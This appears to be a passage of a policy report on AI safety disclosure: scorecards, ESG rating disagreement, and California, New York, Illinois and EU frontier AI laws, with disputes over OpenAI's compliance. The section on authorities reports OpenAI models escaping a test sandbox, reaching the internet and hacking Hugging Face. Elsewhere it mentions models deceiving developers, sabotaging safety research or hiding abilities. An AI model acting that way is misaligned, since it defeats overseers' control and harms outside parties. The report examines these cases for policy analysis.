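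The share of companies that met every data-sharing measure rose from 25% to 33%. Fierce Pharma's *Score! 'Good Pharma' ranking finds uptick in new drug data sharing* says the ranking covered 12 companies, so the number rose from three to four. This count leaves out companies that improved without reaching a perfect score. An opinion article in the BMJ says almost half of the low scorers improved within the 30 days. AstraZeneca promised to report how many data requests it received each year and what it did with them. Novartis, which had given no deadline for sharing data, promised to share it within six months of a drug's approval or 18 months of the trial's end.

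Although there was no comparison group, the scorecard very probably caused these changes, because they happened within a month and matched specific criteria. But the changes were promises, and promising data is easier than handing it over, so only a later check could show whether researchers got the data sooner. The approach may also work less well outside large companies, since the smaller firms that the scorers added later responded less when contacted.

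### Why do raters disagree about the same company?

Investors can choose between many ESG ratings, which often conflict. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six major rating agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved perfectly together. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings was 0.92.

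Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is which subjects an agency includes, measurement is how it assesses each subject, and weight is how much each subject counts. In an invented example, two agencies rate one company out of 100. The first gives it 80 for emissions and 60 for its treatment of workers, and averages the two to get 70. The second agency does things differently:

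- Measurement: it judges treatment of workers by the number of lawsuits rather than by staff turnover, and gives the company 20 instead of 60. The average falls from 70 to 50.
- Scope: it also rates lobbying, where the company gets 20. The average of the three subjects is 40.
- Weight: it counts treatment of workers as 40% of the total and the other two as 30% each. The final rating is 38.

Of the 32-point gap, 20 points come from measurement, 10 from scope and 2 from weight, although taking the steps in another order would change the split somewhat. For the real agencies, Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight.

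Differences in measurement are the hardest for a user to fix. An investor who disagrees with an agency's weights can apply different ones, and can ignore a subject that seems irrelevant. But if one agency judges treatment of workers by lawsuits and another by staff turnover, reweighting won't make those scores agree. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it better on individual subjects, which suggests that the overall opinion influenced the individual scores.

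Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Suppose a company says nothing about injuries, and two agencies both assume it is average. It then reports 300 injuries, down from 400 the year before, in an industry where similar companies have 200. One agency raises its rating because injuries fell, and the other lowers its rating because the number is still high.

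This makes agreement between raters a poor test of whether disclosure has improved. It isn't a good reason for companies to stay silent, because two agencies that make the same guess may both be wrong. But conflicting ratings can weaken the pressure on a company, since it can't tell which change would satisfy investors.

### Which companies respond?

A bad rating can change what a company does. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, studied several hundred American companies and found that those given poor environmental ratings by one agency later cut their toxic emissions more than those with better ratings or none. The effect was strongest in highly regulated industries and among companies with cheap ways to improve.

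Poorly rated companies might have improved anyway because they had the most room to improve. Chatterji and Toffel partly dealt with this problem by using an expansion of the agency's ratings, which gave many companies a rating for reasons unrelated to their own plans. They also measured success with a government inventory of emissions, which was better than using the rating itself because a company couldn't improve its emissions figures just by rewriting a policy.

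Pressure from customers seems to lead AI companies to disclose more. Some companies told the Stanford team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. In 2025, the four companies that mainly sold to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that sold to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask questions than a person using a chatbot. But four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

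The largest AI companies may only need to avoid the bottom of a ranking. The 2025 transparency index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking mostly pressures the companies with the lowest scores, and only if their customers or regulators care. Midjourney and xAI shared last place with 14 points, and xAI later got an F from the safety panel.

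### Points for volume

A company can raise its score with less effort by choosing the easier disclosures. In the transparency index, publishing terms of use earns one point, the same as publishing a risk evaluation that outsiders can repeat. In 2025, all 13 companies earned the point for terms of use, but only IBM earned the one for a repeatable risk evaluation.

Suppose a scorecard gives companies one point for each item they disclose. Alder publishes its terms of use, a change log, a product roadmap and a list of the main places customers can get its model. Birch publishes the results of its risk tests, the code and prompts for repeating them, and the names of the outsiders who tested the model before release. Alder earns four points and Birch three, although Birch disclosed much more about safety.

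Companies can also earn the same point for disclosing very different amounts of detail. OpenAI earned the point for reporting risk evaluations of o3, even though its report satisfied only 8 of 22 applicable STREAM items on one biology test. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only two gave the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

Answers have also become longer. Wan and colleagues attribute this mostly to their own instructions, which ask for complete answers rather than links. Some of the extra text explains a refusal to disclose. Google, for example, acknowledged that it didn't disclose information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk that rivals could work out its methods. These explanations earn no points, but readers can learn from them that the information exists and why the company is withholding it.

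The Stanford team has tried to reward substance by making its indicators stricter, which is partly why its 2025 scores are so hard to compare with earlier ones. It could keep a core of indicators fixed to measure change and tighten the others. Whenever it tightened one, it could score one year's reports under both versions to show how many points companies lost only because the indicator became stricter.

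## What do the new frontier AI laws require, and have reports converged?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information. Scorecards can only give a bad grade to companies that don't disclose it. Uneven reporting was one of California's stated reasons for SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The legislature found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes almost the same finding.

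Even so, none of the three state laws contains a standard form for reporting a safety test.

### Which laws are in force?

As of early December 2026, only California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EU's AI Act apply to new models. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit.

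The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most of the duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, poses a systemic risk and so needs a safety report.

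| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Fixed fields or free text | Seven basic fields, the rest free text | Same as California | Same, but with machine-readable summaries | Set documentation form; safety report with required contents |
| Common measures of risk | None | None, but the regulator can add reporting rules | None | None; each developer defines its own risk tiers |
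| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also evaluate models |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, security and public safety, with reasons | Same as California | Same, but the auditor sees the full text | The public may get only a summary |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

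The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. A $1 million fine in California is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company that counts as large there. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to €600 million. California's penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that leaves out the basic fields faces no fine under it.

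### What the public gets

All three state laws require large developers to publish the same two kinds of document. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes California's and New York's requirements for these documents as identical.

One is the safety framework, which has to cover ten subjects. These include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. The other is a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as this report. It must contain:

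- seven basic facts: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use;
- from large developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework.

Every company can fill in the seven basic facts in the same way, but none of those facts is about safety testing. The summaries are about safety, but the laws don't specify what they must include, so a developer doesn't have to give the number of questions in a test, the elicitation methods or a human baseline. Google's 2025 report, the weakest of the three that Reed and colleagues scored, could therefore have met this part of the law.

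The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. Developers can still leave out bias, privacy and most other subjects on which Reuel and colleagues found reporting in decline.

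### What only an authority sees

Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois replace the 15-day deadline with 72 hours. These documents are exempt from public-records laws, and the public gets only anonymous totals once a year. California's first report of these totals is due by 1 January 2027.

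This resembles the split in medical device regulation, except that California's office gets a summary rather than the full file. An FDA reviewer can demand the underlying test results, but SB 53 doesn't expressly give the office that power. If developers redact anything, they must keep the full version for five years, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to look.

New York and Illinois have each added provisions that could eventually make reports easier to compare. New York's law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles the ten subjects, and it lets a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements, which could include a template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to help outsiders verify claims about models. But it doesn't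 prescribe common labels, so software could collect every developer's hacking score without showing which scores came from tests that allowed ten attempts. European sustainability reports, by contrast, will have a shared list of labels before companies start tagging them.

### The company writes its own rules

Under SB 53, a developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, and it publishes these decisions in a framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told *Fortune*. The law requires the developer to follow its framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue if the developer doesn't, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

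This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than criticism. But developers' frameworks contain different promises, so even perfect enforcement would leave their reports different from one another.

The design may also discourage precise promises. In an invented example, Alder promises to publish ratings of every new model on four risks, while Birch promises to consider the same risks "where appropriate". If Alder publishes three ratings and forgets the fourth, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty, but Birch may have done nothing wrong even if it publishes none. Although Alder has told the public more, its lawyers might advise it to use vaguer wording like Birch's next year.

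Developers also have reasons to make their promises clear. Customers may prefer the company with the clearer promise, and the reviewers who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute can mark down a vague one. The law also requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. However, a developer could change its framework, release a model under the new version, and publish and justify the change up to 30 days later. Until then, readers might be checking the model's system card against a framework that no longer applies.

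### The European form and the G7 questionnaire

The EU's code is much more specific. Its documentation form has set fields for details such as a model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Developers filling it in give the number of parameters, a measure of a model's size, to at least two significant figures. A reader with two completed forms could compare many of the entries directly.

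The developer must also write a safety report for each model with systemic risk. The report must explain how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would help with one of the gaps Reed and colleagues found in 2025, the lack of example questions.

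But these documents go to the Commission's AI Office, and companies that build products on the model get part of the documentation form. The public is entitled only to summaries of the safety framework and report, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The only detailed form open to everyone is a compulsory summary of training data, which does not cover safety tests. Researchers could count the empty fields on ClinicalTrials.gov because that registry is public, but they can't do this for the European documentation forms, so there is no public evidence on how well developers complete them.

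The G7's questionnaire is public but voluntary. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run it since February 2025. Organisations use it to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI in seven areas, such as evaluating risks, security and governance. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered in the first round.

Every participant answers the same questions, so readers can easily find the passages on a given subject. But the answers are mostly prose about policies and processes. If one company answers a question about testing with a list of methods and another describes who approves a release, readers can't tell which one tests more thoroughly. Companies can also ignore the questionnaire, so it does little to make disclosures more complete.

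### A dispute about one sentence

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework and the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the framework and therefore the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

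The framework required safeguards to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from behaving deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were required only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

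Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

That last point is the strongest, whichever reading is correct. When a regulator writes an unclear rule, a company can ask what it means. Here OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition, and the public learned of its interpretation when the model was released. California's Attorney General could still have disagreed, but his office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

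### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It states that it is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its "own approach", and that framework can go beyond the legal requirements.

The new framework has four categories of risk. For three of them, it describes three tiers of increasing capability.

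| Category in the new framework | Tiers | Nearest category in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Biology and chemistry only |
| Harmful manipulation | None described yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement, which covers part of it |

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. In the system cards, OpenAI instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework.

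OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

Readers lost little on cybersecurity. The description of tier 3 is very close to the Preparedness Framework's definition of "Critical", so anyone who knew that Astra was "Critical" could guess its tier. The gap is bigger for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it as a whole. A system card might discuss how a model behaves when it tries to avoid oversight, but without a tier, readers can't tell how serious OpenAI thinks the risk is.

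Whether the omission was illegal depends on facts that only OpenAI knows. If it assigned tiers but didn't publish them, it may have broken SB 53, which requires a summary of the results of assessments under the framework, because a tier seems to be such a result. If it never assigned them, it could point to the framework's statement that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". That could excuse it for manipulation, for which it hasn't described any tiers. The excuse is less convincing for the other three categories, because the framework also says that the company reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk.

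A third possibility is that the tiers are in a document the public can't see. The framework uses the name "Safety and Security Model Report" for both the report to the EU's AI Office and the transparency report California requires, but only California's must be public. As in Dye's model of disclosure, readers of these three cards can't tell whether a result exists.

If a court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. It could be higher if each missing category counted as a separate violation.

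### What the authorities have done

California's public action against OpenAI has so far centred on an incident and the company's safety claims rather than on the missing tiers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment, exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident in August. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

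Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the hack itself. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

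On 17 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't mention public nuisance, so the case goes at least partly beyond that law. No authority appears to have ruled on either of the Midas Project's complaints.

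California has acted faster than the FDA did with clinical trials. The FDA issued its first formal notice in 2021, 14 years after Congress required sponsors to report results, while California served a subpoena nine months after SB 53 took effect. But the subpoena followed an incident that made the news, so it doesn't show that anyone in the state government routinely checks system cards for omissions. So far, a small non-profit has done that publicly.

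### Flexibility or verification?

The best recent defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank. It argues that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 deals with this by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

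Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also disclose that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three know the subject well, but they now work for organisations that the law regulates or that implement it.

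Past tests for dangerous capabilities support the argument for flexibility. If a law in early 2025 had required the single-answer version of the virology test, developers might still be using a format that hid the difference between o3 and o1. Fixed thresholds could become outdated just as quickly.

The argument is much weaker for the basic facts about a test. A developer can report the number of questions, the attempts per task and the exact model version for any test, including tests not yet invented. A law could require these facts and let developers choose the test, much as a trial registry requires sponsors to name a primary outcome but lets them choose it.

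Critics mostly object that SB 53 relies on trust and doesn't require verification. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 so that auditors had time to prepare. The final law doesn't require them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill also lost an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

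SB 53 has other ways of exposing false claims. It protects employees who report violations, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and bans misleading statements. These measures can work well when someone inside a company knows a report is wrong and is willing to come forward, but they are less useful against an honest mistake or a gap that nobody has noticed.

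### The audit in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's disclosure rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. An auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's missing risk tiers broke its promise, and could have checked internal records to see whether the tiers existed.

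The auditor gets the unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report must list the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information they saw. Staufer and colleagues found most of these details missing from outside evaluators' reports. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of getting it.

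The audit has some of the weaknesses of the old system in Gujarat, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and nobody repeats a sample of its checks. State officials are entitled to see only a redacted report, so they may not be able to judge the auditor's work themselves.

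Nor will the audit make reports comparable by itself, because the auditor checks each developer against that developer's own framework.

### Have the reports become more alike?

The laws now overlap enough that a company can write one document for several governments. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three state laws as a de facto national standard, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU. The framework's four risk categories are the four that the EU's code requires developers to assess. Google and xAI already used similar categories, so the companies' lists of risks now look more alike.

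So far, OpenAI's legal document has converged in this way, but its system cards have not. The card for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, still uses the Preparedness Framework's three categories. This looks like decoupling, where what a company displays differs from what it does. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI wants to keep its cards comparable with earlier ones and was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework. This will be easier to judge once readers see whether the next version adopts the four categories.

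Nor did companies' explanations of changes to their frameworks clearly improve in Zhu's small comparison of revisions before and after January 2026.

The laws should have more effect on whether and when a company publishes anything. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. That delay would have violated SB 53 if the law had been in effect and the model had been above the computing threshold. OpenAI also couldn't avoid a report just by saying a model was "not a frontier model", as it did with GPT-4.1, because the law now defines the term.

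Two gaps remain. Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders can't tell which models are above the threshold. In its yearly advice on SB 53's definitions, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The law also requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer first decides whether a model qualifies, using criteria it explains in its framework. The dispute over Google's Deep Think update in February 2026 was about this kind of judgement.

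Nobody seems to have measured the difference the first year made. The most direct way would be to have the same scorers apply the STREAM checklist to each company's cards from before and after January 2026, and to record how many days passed between each model's release and its card. Any change would be hard to attribute to SB 53, because the checklist itself, the EU's code and the first Californian framework duties all arrived within about six months of each other. Comparing developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue would better isolate the effect of California's rules, since only the larger ones have to summarise their risk assessments, but there may be too few companies near that line to learn much.
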